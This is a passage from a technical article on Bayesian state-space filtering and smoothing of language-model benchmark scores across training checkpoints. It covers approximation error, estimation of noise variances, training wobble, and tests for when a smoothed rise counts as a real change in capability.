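The Laplace method linearises again until it reaches the peak, so what remains is mostly skew. The exact distribution has a longer upper tail than lower tail, which puts its mean above its mode. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, derives a correction from the third derivative of the log-density. For a plain logistic link it is

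mean − mode ≈ I(2p − 1) / (2(I + 1/P)²)

where I = np(1 − p) is the information at the mode. In the all-correct example this adds 0.030 and gives 4.347, against an exact mean of 4.346. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the correction reduces the error in the mean from order 1/√n to order 1/n^(3/2), for a state with one part.

If the prediction is very vague, 1/P is negligible and the shift becomes (2p − 1)/(2√I) standard deviations. Near the ceiling, this is roughly 1/(2√w), where w is the number of wrong answers. On a 400-question test, the mean is 0.25 standard deviations above the mode with 4 wrong answers and 0.03 standard deviations above it with 100. Smaller tests have larger errors because they have fewer wrong answers at the same score. On a 36-question test, a score of 90% gives a shift of 0.22 standard deviations.

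These errors matter much less when the prediction has a small standard deviation. The next table keeps the mean of 3 and the perfect score on 400 questions, and varies only this standard deviation. Each entry is a mean with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Prediction's standard deviation | Extended filter | Laplace | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 3.20 (0.10) | 3.20 (0.10) | 3.20 (0.10) |
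| 0.50 | 3.86 (0.21) | 4.32 (0.33) | 4.35 (0.33) |
| 1.00 | 3.99 (0.23) | 5.20 (0.56) | 5.30 (0.57) |

The first row is the case that a filter with Q = 0.0025 settles into when the score is near 95%. Large errors are therefore a risk at the first checkpoint of a run on an easy benchmark, at a checkpoint after a long gap, and in a model with a large Q. In the middle of the scale, even an uncertain prediction causes little error.

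*How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2022) bounds the error in the Laplace mean and variance for a given finite sample. An analyst who wants a guarantee can use these bounds without knowing the true parameter. The paper works them out for standard models including logistic regression.

### Whether the error builds up over a run

Each update starts from a prediction that already contains the errors of earlier updates, so small errors could in principle accumulate. Koyama and colleagues show that in their Laplace-Gaussian filter they don't, under certain conditions. The result uses a number γ that measures how concentrated the updated density is. It grows with the information in the observations and with the inverse of the process noise. The conditions are:

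- The log-density divided by γ keeps a constant size as γ grows, and has five derivatives.
- It has a single interior peak, with negative curvature there.
- The density of the step from one state to the next is smooth, and the integral in the predict step is finite.
- The derivatives stay within fixed bounds at all times.

The error in the filtered mean is then at most a constant divided by γ at every time step, or a constant divided by γ² for the second-order version. The smoother's error has the same order. Going beyond second order does not improve this rate, because replacing a skewed distribution with a normal one still leaves an error of order 1/γ².

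The proof splits the error after each step into a fresh part, from the newest normal approximation, and an inherited part. Each new observation shrinks the inherited part by a factor of order 1/γ. Older errors therefore form a geometric series whose sum stays bounded however long the run is. In the steady state of the running example, the gain is 0.39, so 61% of an error in the predicted mean remains after each update. If every update added a fresh error ε, the total would approach ε/0.39, or 2.6ε. Errors last longer near the ceiling. At a score of 99%, the gain is only 0.09 and the total would approach 11ε.

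Lange (2020), in *Bellman filtering for state-space models*, objects that the condition on derivatives is hard to verify, since it concerns the filter's output, and so strict that it excludes even linear models with normal noise. Those models fail the condition because the log of a normal density is quadratic, so its slope is unbounded. Koyama and colleagues say that their model meets the condition if the state is bounded, but a random walk doesn't guarantee that.

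Lange proves a different result for a family of filters that includes the Laplace-Gaussian filter. If the log-likelihood is strictly concave and twice continuously differentiable, the update always shrinks an error in the predicted mean, however large. Binomial counts with a plain logistic link meet this condition. The result shows that the filter recovers from a bad starting estimate, which is weaker than showing that it stays close to the exact distribution. Another part of the theorem shows that updates pull the estimate towards a small region around the true state on average, but it requires the log-likelihood's curvature to stay above some positive minimum. The logistic link doesn't meet this requirement, because the curvature goes to zero as the success probability approaches 0 or 1.

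Koyama and colleagues also measured the approximation's error by simulating 100 neurons over 30 time steps and inferring a hidden state with 6 to 30 dimensions. For a nearly exact reference, they averaged ten particle filters with a million particles each. The table gives squared errors. The last column is the error of the exact posterior mean as an estimate of the true state, which no filter can avoid.

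| Dimensions | Laplace, first order | Laplace, second order | 100 particles | Exact mean against true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00003 | 0.0000008 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.0002 | 0.00006 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

With six dimensions, a particle filter needed about 10,000 particles to match the first-order method and about a million to match the second-order one. At equal accuracy, the first-order method was roughly 1,000 times faster. More importantly, its squared error was about a thousandth of the unavoidable error (last column), so a better approximation could hardly have improved the estimates. The two methods also did about equally well over 88 trials of recordings from a monkey's motor cortex.

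These simulations favoured the Laplace method, because every filter started from the true state and never had a vague prediction. They also had no guessing floor, and a guessing floor can break the single-peak condition.

### Exact filtering on a grid

With a single latent trend, an analyst can avoid the approximation. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) track players' changing skills from match results in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*. They note that exact filtering and smoothing are generally practical only for linear models with normal noise and for models with a moderate number of discrete states. Restricting capability to a grid of values turns the capability model into one with discrete states. For the running example, 601 values from −4 to 8, spaced 0.02 apart, are plenty.

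Let g_i be the grid values and A_ij the probability of moving from g_i to g_j between checkpoints. A_ij is proportional to exp(−(g_j − g_i)²/(2Q)), scaled so that the probabilities of leaving each value sum to one. With p_j the chance of a correct answer at g_j, the filter for a checkpoint with k correct answers out of n is

predicted_j = Σ_i filtered_i × A_ij

filtered_j ∝ predicted_j × p_j^k × (1 − p_j)^(n−k)

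where the filtered values on the left belong to the new checkpoint and those on the right to the one before. The smoother then works backwards from the last checkpoint:

smoothed_i = filtered_i × Σ_j A_ij × smoothed_j / predicted_j

Here predicted_j and smoothed_j belong to the next checkpoint. The grid turns all the integrals into finite sums. Both passes over 20 checkpoints take about 14 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. The grid doesn't use a normal approximation, so it works with perfect scores, and adding a guessing floor or a ceiling changes only the p_j.

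The remaining error comes from the spacing and the ends of the grid. As the spacing shrinks, the sums approach the integrals. *Sequential Bayesian Inference for Dynamic State Space Model Parameters* (Bhattacharya and Wilson, 2014) uses this fact for a grid over fixed parameters. *Grid Based Nonlinear Filtering Revisited* (2016) proves that grid filters for the state converge to the exact filter.

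A coarse grid can be accurate enough for a single update. Fifteen points spaced 0.25 apart, from 2.75 to 6.25, reproduce the all-correct example to three decimals. Over a whole run, that grid would fail because the state would almost never move between grid values. With a process standard deviation of 0.05, a jump of 0.25 is a five-sigma event. The spacing should be no larger than the process standard deviation.

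The range matters most when scores are perfect, because the likelihood doesn't fall off at high capability values. *Stable approximation schemes for optimal filters* (2018) gives conditions under which cutting off the range keeps the filter's error below a chosen limit at all times. *On a class of constrained Bayesian filters and their numerical implementation* (2025) finds that under weaker conditions the error bounds are no longer uniform over time. For a run of 20 checkpoints, it is enough to check whether widening the range and halving the spacing changes the answer.

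### Checks for several latent capabilities

Grids quickly become impractical as the state gains dimensions. In Lange's example, 100 values in each of five dimensions make ten billion combinations to store at every time step. Duffield and colleagues store less by keeping a separate distribution for each player's skill, which treats the skills as independent given the results. The same shortcut would work for separate capabilities, but it discards the correlation that arises when one benchmark depends on two of them. For example, if a score could reflect either better reading or better arithmetic, the two estimates should be negatively correlated.

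Importance reweighting keeps the correlation. The analyst draws whole paths from the Laplace smoother and gives each path the weight

w = Π_t p(k_t | x_t) / p̃(z_t | x_t)

The numerator is the binomial probability of the actual count. The denominator is the normal density of the working score z_t, which the Laplace smoother used in its place. The state equation is the same in both models, so it cancels. Weighted averages over the paths approach the exact smoothed values as the number of paths grows. Multiplying the average weight by the approximate model's likelihood gives an estimate of the exact model's likelihood.

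In the all-correct example, a draw two standard deviations above the Laplace mode gets 1.23 times the weight of a draw at the mode, and a draw two standard deviations below gets 0.75 times. These weights are even enough that 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 980 independent draws from the exact distribution. But weights multiply across checkpoints, so if 20 checkpoints each added this much variation, the 1,000 paths would be equivalent to about 750 independent paths.

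Reweighting can't correct a poor approximation. If the draws came from the extended filter, only about 1% of them would lie above the exact mean, and that 1% would have to represent nearly half of the distribution. Very uneven weights are therefore a warning sign of a poor approximation. Koyama and colleagues add that normal distributions are poorly suited to this kind of sampling because their tails are thin, and that heavier-tailed distributions often work better.

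For long series, Helske and Vihola's guided particle filter applies such weights step by step. Their software picks the smallest number of particles that keeps the standard deviation of the log-weights below one, and 10 to 20 are typically enough for small and moderate problems. They tested the filter on 200 simulated counts that followed a random walk with drift, with the noise parameters unknown. The results agreed with those from Stan, a general-purpose sampling program, and the run took 45 seconds, compared with 58 minutes for Stan.

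The weights can be even when the approximation has missed a second peak in the exact distribution, if no draw reaches that peak. A variational fit can also miss peaks. Courts, Wills and Schön (2021), in *Gaussian Variational State Estimation for Nonlinear State-Space Models*, warn that a single-peaked distribution fitted to one with several peaks can settle on one of them and understate the uncertainty. Starting the smoother from several different paths is a useful check that takes little extra computation.

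### Compared with a wrong noise model

Lange simulated 1,000 series from each of ten models. With the true parameters, the approximate filter's average error was at most about 0.3% higher than that of a much slower method that finds the most probable path directly. In one model with heavy-tailed observation noise, an ordinary Kalman filter, which ignores the heavy tails, had an average error about 8% higher than the slower method. Its largest error in a series averaged 1.74, compared with 0.97 for the approximate filter. None of the ten models had binomial counts, so the percentages don't carry over directly to benchmark scores.

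In the running example, the choice of approximation matters far less than wrong assumptions about the noise. If the steady filter predicts 0 and a checkpoint gets 216 of 400 questions right, the extended and Laplace filters both move to 0.062, and they differ by about 0.00001. If training wobble doubles the variance of the fresh noise from 0.01 to 0.02 without the analyst knowing, the filter still reports a standard error of 0.062, but its actual error is 0.080, and its 95% intervals contain the truth about 88% of the time. Shared question-sampling error makes the level estimate even worse, as it lowered the smoother's coverage to about 72%.

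Once the filter has settled, the noise model still matters more than the approximation, even near the ceiling. At a predicted score of 99%, a perfect result raises the extended and Laplace estimates by about 0.096 each, with a difference of 0.0004. Gaining or losing two answers through wobble would move either estimate by about 0.05. Approximation error is the larger problem only when the prediction is uncertain and the score is either nearly perfect or far from the prediction. In those cases, the Laplace method or a grid removes most or all of the error.

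A grid computes the exact answer for the model it is given, so it doesn't correct wrong noise assumptions. If the model left out the wobble, the grid's intervals would cover the truth about as poorly as the Kalman filter's. Testing the intervals on runs simulated from the same model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the simulated scores would lack the wobble too.

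## How much should the trend be smoothed?

The examples so far have treated the process noise Q as known. In practice an analyst has to choose or estimate it, and the result decides how widely the smoother averages. What counts is the ratio of process noise to observation noise,

q = Q/R

When q is small, the state-space model treats most movement in the scores as noise, and the smoother spreads its weights over many checkpoints. When q is large, the smoothed trend stays close to the individual scores.

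For a random walk in the middle of a long run, the smoothed precision is 1/P + 1/(P + Q), where P is the filter's steady-state variance. Since P(P + Q) = QR, the smoothed variance simplifies to

R √(q/(q + 4))

The table keeps R = 0.01 and changes only q. The last column is for a run that scores 50% at every checkpoint except one, which scores 54%.

| q | Process standard deviation, log-odds | Standard error of smoothed trend | Weight on a checkpoint's own score | Rise in the trend at the 54% score |
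|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 5% | 0.2 points |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 24% | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.084 | 71% | 2.8 points |

All three rows could come from the same scores. The first standard error is small only because the model assumes that capability hardly moves, so it is no evidence for that assumption. (Twenty checkpoints are also too few for so much averaging. In the middle of such a run, the first standard error would be 0.026.)

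### Estimating the process noise

The usual way to estimate Q is to ask how well each value would have forecast the scores. Let v_t = y_t − m_(t|t-1) be the Kalman filter's forecast error and F_t = P_(t|t-1) + R its expected variance. The log-likelihood of Q is then

log L(Q) = −½ Σ [log(2πF_t) + v_t²/F_t]

and the analyst picks the Q that makes it largest. If Q is too small, the errors are large compared with F_t and the second term grows. If Q is too large, the first term grows. Li, Kenney and Gu (2026), in *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error*, use this likelihood for noisy series of gut bacteria.

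With binomial counts and a logistic link, the formula is approximate. Helske and Vihola take the likelihood of the Laplace approximation and correct it for the difference between the exact and approximate observation densities at the most probable path. A grid filter gives the exact value by summing the logarithm of Σ_j predicted_j × (binomial probability of the count at g_j) over checkpoints.

Expectation-maximisation is another way to climb the same likelihood. The analyst runs the smoother with the current Q, then replaces Q with the average squared movement of capability that the smoother implies:

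new Q = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [(m_(t|T) − m_(t-1|T))² + P_(t|T) + P_(t-1|T) − 2G_(t-1)P_(t|T)]

and repeats. The variance terms matter because a smoothed path moves less than capability does. In the running example, the squared movements of the smoothed path average 0.0006, about a quarter of the true Q of 0.0025. No round can lower the likelihood, but the steps shrink with Q², so the method crawls when the best value is zero. An analyst who stops early may report a small positive Q that only reflects where the algorithm stopped.

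Q is hard to estimate from twenty checkpoints because very different values of Q lead to similar forecast errors. The standard deviation of these errors settles at 0.105 with q = 0.01 and at 0.128 with q = 0.25. An estimate of that standard deviation from the run's 19 forecast errors is uncertain by about 16%.

Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level*, model, derives the large-sample variance of the estimated ratio. If the analyst already knows R, his result reduces to

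2[q(q + 4)]^(3/2) / ((q + 2)N)

where N is the number of changes between scores. For q = 0.25 and N = 19, the standard error is 0.23, nearly as large as q itself. It rises to 0.31 if the analyst must estimate R too. A standard error of 0.05 would take almost 400 checkpoints. These figures are rough, since Shephard also found that the normal approximation needs a long series before it is useful.

### Estimates of exactly zero

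Because a variance can't be negative, the likelihood is highest at Q = 0 when the scores contain no more slow movement than observation noise alone would produce. The smoother then returns the average of all 20 scores at every checkpoint. A local linear trend model with both process variances at zero gives a straight line.

Such estimates are common even when capability changes. *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) simulated how often they occur and found that the probability depends on T√q. The table applies these results to 20 checkpoints.

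| True q | T√q | Zero estimates, starting level fitted as a parameter | Zero estimates, vague prior on starting level | Zero estimates, median-unbiased methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 88% | 57% | 42–44% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 30% | 13% | 7–9% |

Their simulations had 500 time steps, but a direct calculation for 20 checkpoints with a vague prior and known R gives nearly the same probabilities, 57% and 14%, for the two positive values of q. The treatment of the starting level makes a large difference, as Shephard and Harvey had already pointed out in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level Model* (1990). Software that fits capability at the first checkpoint as a free parameter will often flatten a trend that a vague prior would have kept.

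Gelman (2011) writes that a variance estimate of zero usually means the likelihood contains little information, rather than that the variance is close to zero. How much a zero estimate matters depends on the true value. If an analyst set Q to zero for every run and the true q were 0.01, the error at the last checkpoint would be 0.033 log-odds, little worse than the 0.031 from the correct filter, but the 95% intervals would cover the truth only 81% of the time. If the true q were 0.25, the error would be 0.126 and coverage 27%. Runs that produce zero estimates are flatter than average, so setting Q to zero does less harm in those runs than these figures suggest.

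Stock and Watson proposed median-unbiased methods, which aim for an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. These methods start from a test for a shift in the mean and look up the noise ratio q that would typically produce the observed test result. When q is not small, they are less precise than maximum likelihood with a vague prior.

Estimates of how much a trend moves can also be too large. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate of interest* (Buncic, 2020) examines an influential model by Holston, Laubach and Williams, who used a median-unbiased method to avoid estimates of zero. One component of their natural rate follows a random walk, and they estimated the standard deviation of its quarterly changes at 0.150. Buncic argues that they applied the method to a misspecified equation. After he corrected the equation, the estimate fell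 to 0.004 and most of the component's long downward trend disappeared. On simulated data in which the component never moved, the original procedure gave an average noise ratio of up to 0.029, close to the 0.030 it had given on the real data.

### When both kinds of noise are unknown

Ecologists have the same problem with animal counts and tracking data. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, tested how well maximum likelihood recovers the parameters of a simple linear model:

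y_t = x_t + e_t

x_t = ρx_(t-1) + w_t

With ρ = 0.7, the state keeps returning towards zero. They fixed the standard deviation of the measurement error at 0.1 and varied the process noise so that the ratio of measurement error to process noise was 10, 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1. For each ratio they simulated 200 series of 100 observations and estimated both noises and ρ. They gave the fitting software the starting state, which should have made the estimation easier.

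In 29.6% of the 1,400 series, the error of the estimated states was more than 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. These failures were concentrated where measurement error was large relative to process noise, which is where smoothing is most useful. Many estimates of the measurement error were close to zero, so the estimated states just copied the observations. This is the opposite problem from a zero estimate for Q.

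To see why, subtract ρ times each observation from the next:

y_t − ρy_(t-1) = w_t + e_t − ρe_(t-1)

If w_t is tiny, the terms in ρ cancel and y_t is almost pure noise for any value of ρ. At a ratio of 10, the state accounts for only about 2% of the variance of the observations. Many combinations of the three parameters then fit equally well, and the likelihood has flat stretches or several peaks. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues gave the software the true states for a few of the problematic series, the estimation problem went away.

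Fixing the measurement error at its true value reduced the share of badly estimated series from 29.6% to 5.0%. Some series were still badly estimated because a change in ρ can offset a change in the process noise when both have little effect on the data. Some estimates stayed at the edge of the permitted range, and some confidence intervals covered all of it.

The random walk used for capability fixes ρ at 1. This version did better in their tests, although some estimates still reached the boundary when the ratio was 10. Using series of 500 observations also helped, but not enough when measurement error was at least five times the process noise. In the running example, the ratio is 2 for q = 0.25 and 10 for q = 0.01, and the series is a fifth as long as their shorter ones.

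In a study of 15 polar bears, researchers wanted to separate swimming and walking from the drift of sea ice. For three bears, the estimated error in the ice data was almost zero, even though they had used the same ice as the others. These three also had some of the highest estimates of voluntary movement, a stand-in for energy use. An estimate of observation noise is similarly suspect if it is far lower for one benchmark than for similar ones.

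### Priors and averaging over Q

A prior on Q adds information that the scores lack, but a prior that looks vague can be strong. In *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models*, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus (2022) criticise the popular inverse-gamma prior because it keeps the variance away from zero. When both of its parameters are set to 0.001, a common choice, its density is about 800 times lower at Q = 0.0001 than at Q = 0.001. On the log-odds scale, this prior nearly rules out the first row of the smoothing table before the analyst sees any scores.

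They recommend starting with a normal prior on √Q, allowing either sign, so that Q can shrink to zero if the data support it. Helske and Vihola's half-normal prior on the standard deviation is equivalent. With a scale of 0.05, it gives a 95% probability that the process standard deviation is below 0.10, or about 2.5 points per checkpoint. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus found that the choice of prior matters little when a quantity clearly changes, but a lot when it is nearly constant.

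A gamma penalty on the standard deviation, which Gelman and his collaborators developed for multilevel models, can provide a single estimate that is never zero. But plugging a single estimate of Q into the smoother treats that estimate as certain. Full Bayesian inference instead draws many values of Q from their posterior distribution, runs the smoother for each, and pools the results. The pooled variance is the average of the smoothed variances plus the variance of the smoothed means across the draws.

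Suppose Q = 0.0001 and Q = 0.0025 are equally probable given the scores. The table gives standard errors for a 20-checkpoint run, and its last column includes only the first part of the pooled variance.

| Estimate | Plug in Q = 0.0001 | Plug in Q = 0.0025 | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the run | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| Last checkpoint | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| Forecast five checkpoints ahead | 0.039 | 0.128 | 0.095 |

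Averaging over Q widens every interval relative to a plug-in estimate that is too low. Forecast intervals widen most, because forecast variance grows by Q at each step. The averaged intervals are narrower than those from a plug-in estimate at the high end. The second part of the variance matters where the scores depart from a smooth path. If the last checkpoint scores 54% after a flat run at 50%, the two values of Q give estimates of 0.016 and 0.062, and this difference raises the averaged standard error from 0.049 to 0.055.

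But averaging depends on the prior. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues refitted their simulations with vague priors, none of the estimates were zero, but many were still biased. The posterior distributions looked smooth, so the problem was harder to notice. The researchers suggest plotting the two noises against each other, because a strong correlation means the data can't separate them. Another option is to simulate runs from the fitted model and refit each one. If the fitted Q is zero, though, all the simulated runs have constant capability, and the resulting intervals reflect the same mistake.

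### Training wobble as a separate component

Since training wobble can last for several checkpoints, the analyst can give it its own equation:

y_t = x_t + z_t + e_t

z_t = φz_(t-1) + a_t

Here z_t is the wobble, a_t is a new random shock at each checkpoint, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the wobble that carries over to the next checkpoint. Changes in z_t therefore fade over later checkpoints, unlike changes in the trend x_t, which persist.

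Suppose the observation variance of 0.01 consists of 0.0036 from decoding and 0.0064 from wobble, with φ = 0.5. A smoother that treats all of it as independent noise gives a standard error of 0.049, but its actual error is 0.060, so its 95% intervals cover the truth only about 89% of the time. Adding a wobble component with known parameters mainly corrects the reported standard error, since the actual error falls only to 0.059.

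The simple model does worse when the analyst estimates its noise variances from such scores. Matching the variance of the score changes and the covariance of neighbouring changes gives, on average, a process noise variance of Q = 0.0057 and a measurement noise variance of R = 0.0052. This Q is more than twice the true value of 0.0025, so the smoothed trend includes wobble that looks like changing capability.

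Distinguishing wobble from trend requires comparing checkpoints that are far apart. Over one checkpoint, wobble contributes 0.0064 to the variance of a change and the trend contributes 0.0025. Over five checkpoints, both contribute about 0.0125. Over longer gaps, the trend's contribution keeps growing while the wobble's levels off, but a 20-checkpoint run contains only three non-overlapping gaps of even five checkpoints.

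Even a much longer series may not settle how much to smooth the trend. Stock and Watson fitted a random-walk trend plus short-memory error to 195 quarters of growth in US output per person. Their maximum likelihood estimates of the postwar decline in annual trend growth ranged from zero to 0.2 percentage points, while their largest median-unbiased estimate was about 0.9 points.

Li and colleagues studied a simpler case, a short-memory state with measurement error and no trend. Even with 300 observations, they could estimate the rate of return reliably only when it was moderate and the measurement error was smaller than the state's variation. A state that returns slowly looks like a random walk, and one that returns very fast looks like measurement noise. With 20 checkpoints, the analyst should therefore base φ mostly on information from outside the run, or compare the trend under several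 values of φ.

### What helps

Evaluating the same checkpoint several times measures decoding noise directly. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite ecological work in which repeating the count within each survey separated process noise from observation noise better than adding surveys did. For language models, repeated evaluations can't reveal wobble between checkpoints, because the weights are the same each time. A few extra checkpoints saved close together can reveal it, since capability has little time to change between them.

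Repeating the same training recipe with extra seeds gives independent samples of the wobble, and the analyst can estimate one Q from all the runs together. With ten runs of 20 checkpoints, the standard error of q in the running example falls from 0.23 to about 0.07 if capability is equally variable in every run. Earlier runs of a similar model can serve the same purpose.

Denser checkpoints help only modestly. Scoring 40 checkpoints instead of 20 over the same training period halves Q per step and, if the errors are independent, lowers the smoothed standard error from 0.049 to 0.042. Keeping 20 checkpoints but using 800 questions lowers it to 0.041. By Shephard's formula, either choice reduces the relative error of the estimated ratio from about 90% to 75%. Denser checkpoints also show how long the wobble lasts.

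The model can handle unevenly spaced checkpoints without new parameters. If two checkpoints are Δ intervals apart, the process variance between them is QΔ, so in the example it is 0.0075 for a gap of three intervals instead of 0.0025 for one. The share of the wobble that remains is φ^Δ, which for φ = 0.5 is 71% after half an interval and 12.5% after three. An analyst who ignores the spacing will smooth too much across long gaps and too little across short ones. The natural unit of spacing is usually training tokens or steps, but capability may change faster early in training, and then a constant Q per token is also wrong.

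Changes in the learning rate alter the noise at known times. If wobble variance is proportional to the learning rate, the analyst can estimate one constant that scales the known schedule instead of a separate variance for each phase. The decay phase may also need its own shift in level. Li and colleagues tested for such changes around known disruptions, including illness and travel, by comparing the likelihood under one set of parameters with the likelihood under separate sets before and after. For most pairs of bacteria, they found a shift in the typical level but no significant change in the rate of return or the process noise. With only a few checkpoints after the decay begins, the same test would detect only large changes in variance.

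## When does a rise in the smoothed trend count as a real change?

In a random walk with Q above zero, capability changes at every checkpoint, so under that model the answer to "did capability change?" is always yes. A useful claim has to specify the kind of change. The common kinds fit into one equation for the scores around a checkpoint τ:

y_t = a + d·t + δS_t + κH_t + γO_t + noise

S_t is 0 before τ and 1 from τ onwards. H_t is 0 up to τ and then takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. O_t is 1 at τ and 0 otherwise.

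| Movement | Term | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | d | gains the same amount at every checkpoint |
| Level shift | δ | jumps at τ and stays there |
| Slope change | κ | starts to gain faster or slower after τ |
| Passing disturbance | γ | is off at τ and then returns |

A disturbance can also last for a few checkpoints, as training wobble does.

Steady drift is easy to mistake for a sudden jump. In the run that climbs steadily from 38% to 62%, the average of any five scores is 0.25 log-odds above the average of the previous five, even though capability didn't jump at any checkpoint. Comparing the two averages can show that capability rose, but it can't show a jump unless the analyst also accounts for a slope.

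### The covariance between two smoothed states

The simplest claim is that capability was higher at checkpoint t than at an earlier checkpoint s. Analysts often judge this by eye, checking whether the 95% bands around the smoothed trend overlap at the two checkpoints. But each band describes one checkpoint on its own, while the claim is about x_t − x_s. The smoother estimates both states from largely the same scores, so their errors are correlated. The variance of the difference is

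Var(x_t − x_s) = P_(t|T) + P_(s|T) − 2C_(s,t)

where C_(s,t) is the covariance of the two states given all the scores. The backward pass already contains what is needed to compute it:

C_(s,t) = G_s × G_(s+1) × … × G_(t−1) × P_(t|T)

Each step back multiplies the covariance by G, because the smoother passes a fraction G of the error at one checkpoint back to the previous checkpoint.

Inverting a single matrix also gives the covariances. *Robust and Trend-Following Student's t-Kalman Smoothers* (Aravkin, Burke and Pillonetto, 2013) writes the smoothing problem with a matrix whose only nonzero entries are on the diagonal and next to it. In the running example, the diagonal entries are 1/R + 2/Q = 900 (500 at the two ends), and the entries beside them are −1/Q = −400. The matrix's inverse has the smoothed variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. With sampled paths, the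 analyst can skip the formula and take the difference within each path.

In the middle of a long run, G is 0.61 and the smoothed standard error is 0.049, which gives:

| Checkpoints apart | Correlation | Standard error of difference | Difference needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.044 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.136 |

The bands stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by 0.193, however far apart the checkpoints are. For neighbouring checkpoints, this is 4.4 standard errors of the difference. Even at ten checkpoints apart, where the errors are nearly independent, it corresponds to a 99.5% interval for the difference. Another common check, whether the later estimate lies outside the earlier band, requires a difference of only 0.097. At ten checkpoints apart, this corresponds to an 84% interval, so the check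 is too lenient.

For example, suppose the smoothed trend rises from 0 at checkpoint 8 to 0.15 at checkpoint 12, or from 50% to 53.7%. The bands at the two checkpoints overlap between 0.053 and 0.097, but the standard error of the difference is 0.065, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.28 and excludes zero. *State-Space Algorithms for Estimating Spike Rate Functions* describes a similar comparison in neuroscience, using confidence bounds for the difference in a neuron's firing rate between any two time intervals.

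### The learning-trial rule

The best-known rule for dating an improvement comes from the 2004 paper by Smith and colleagues on learning curves in animals. The software page at MIT defines the learning trial as the first trial on which one can be 95% certain that the subject performs better than chance for the rest of the experiment. In the paper's simulations, the smoother estimated learning curves with less squared error and identified learning trials more reliably than common alternatives, including moving averages and a change-point test. For a rat trained over 47 days, the smoother dated learning two to four days earlier than the accepted criteria did.

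Researchers apply the rule in different ways. *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* requires the estimate to exceed chance with 95% confidence and to stay above it until the end. *Interneuron-specific gamma synchronization indexes cue uncertainty and prediction errors* takes the earliest trial at which the lower confidence bound exceeds chance, and doesn't mention later trials. This looser version can count a lucky streak as a real change. The strictest version requires a 95% probability that capability is above chance on all the remaining trials, which confidence bands computed separately for each trial can't establish. An analyst can estimate that probability by sampling paths from the model and calculating the share that stay above chance from that trial on.

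The lower bound of a two-sided 95% interval has 2.5% of the probability below it, so using it requires 97.5% certainty instead of the rule's 95%. The Prerau Lab distributes a smoother for right-or-wrong data that returns the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the 5th percentile is the bound that matches the rule. The smoother accepts counts of correct answers out of N, so it can take benchmark scores directly.

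For checkpoints, the reference level need not be chance. In the climb from 38% to 62%, for example, it could be 50%. True capability is above 50% from checkpoint 11, but the rule requires the smoother's estimate to be 1.645 × 0.049 = 0.081 above the reference. If every score equals its expected value, this first happens at checkpoint 13. With 4,000 questions and the same Q, it happens at checkpoint 12. The rule therefore gives the first checkpoint at which the evidence is sufficient, and a larger benchmark moves that point earlier for the same model.

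Chance does not work as the reference when the link has a 25% guessing floor. The probability of a correct answer then exceeds 25% at every finite capability, so the rule is satisfied from the first checkpoint whatever the scores. The analyst should either use the plain logistic link with a reference of −1.10, the log-odds of 25%, or choose a reference score clearly above the floor.

The rule also tests only the level of performance, so a model has a learning trial whether it improves steadily or suddenly.

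### How a random walk spreads a jump

Assume capability is 0 up to checkpoint 10 and 0.2 from checkpoint 11, a jump from 50% to 55%, and leave out the noise.

| Checkpoint | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Smoother | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Moving average of five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

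The smoothed trend starts to rise before the jump, and its largest single step is 0.049, a quarter of the true jump. That step is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference between neighbouring checkpoints. The rise between checkpoints 8 and 13 is 2.2 standard errors. The smoother can therefore detect that capability rose, but it shows the jump as a gradual improvement over several checkpoints.

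The smoother spreads a sudden jump over several checkpoints because the process noise is normally distributed. A step of size w lowers the log-density by w²/(2Q), so one step of 0.2 lowers it by 8, while four steps of 0.05 lower it by 2 in total. This difference outweighs the slightly worse fit to the nearby scores. A larger Q would preserve more of the jump, but also more of the noise.

Moving averages have the same problem, and their error estimates are less accurate. If capability follows the random walk in the example, an average of five scores has an actual standard error of 0.055, compared with 0.049 for the smoother. The binomial formula gives 0.045, which is too low because it assumes capability was constant over the five checkpoints.

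Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, criticise moving windows for this assumption. They trained gerbils to avoid a shock in three sessions of 60 trials. One of their example animals learned within the first session, one within the second, and one around the break between them. A window that spans the break can't reproduce a sudden step there. They instead fit a logistic regression within each window, so the log-odds can rise or fall linearly, and they fit each session separately. They choose the window size by testing how well it predicts held-out trials.

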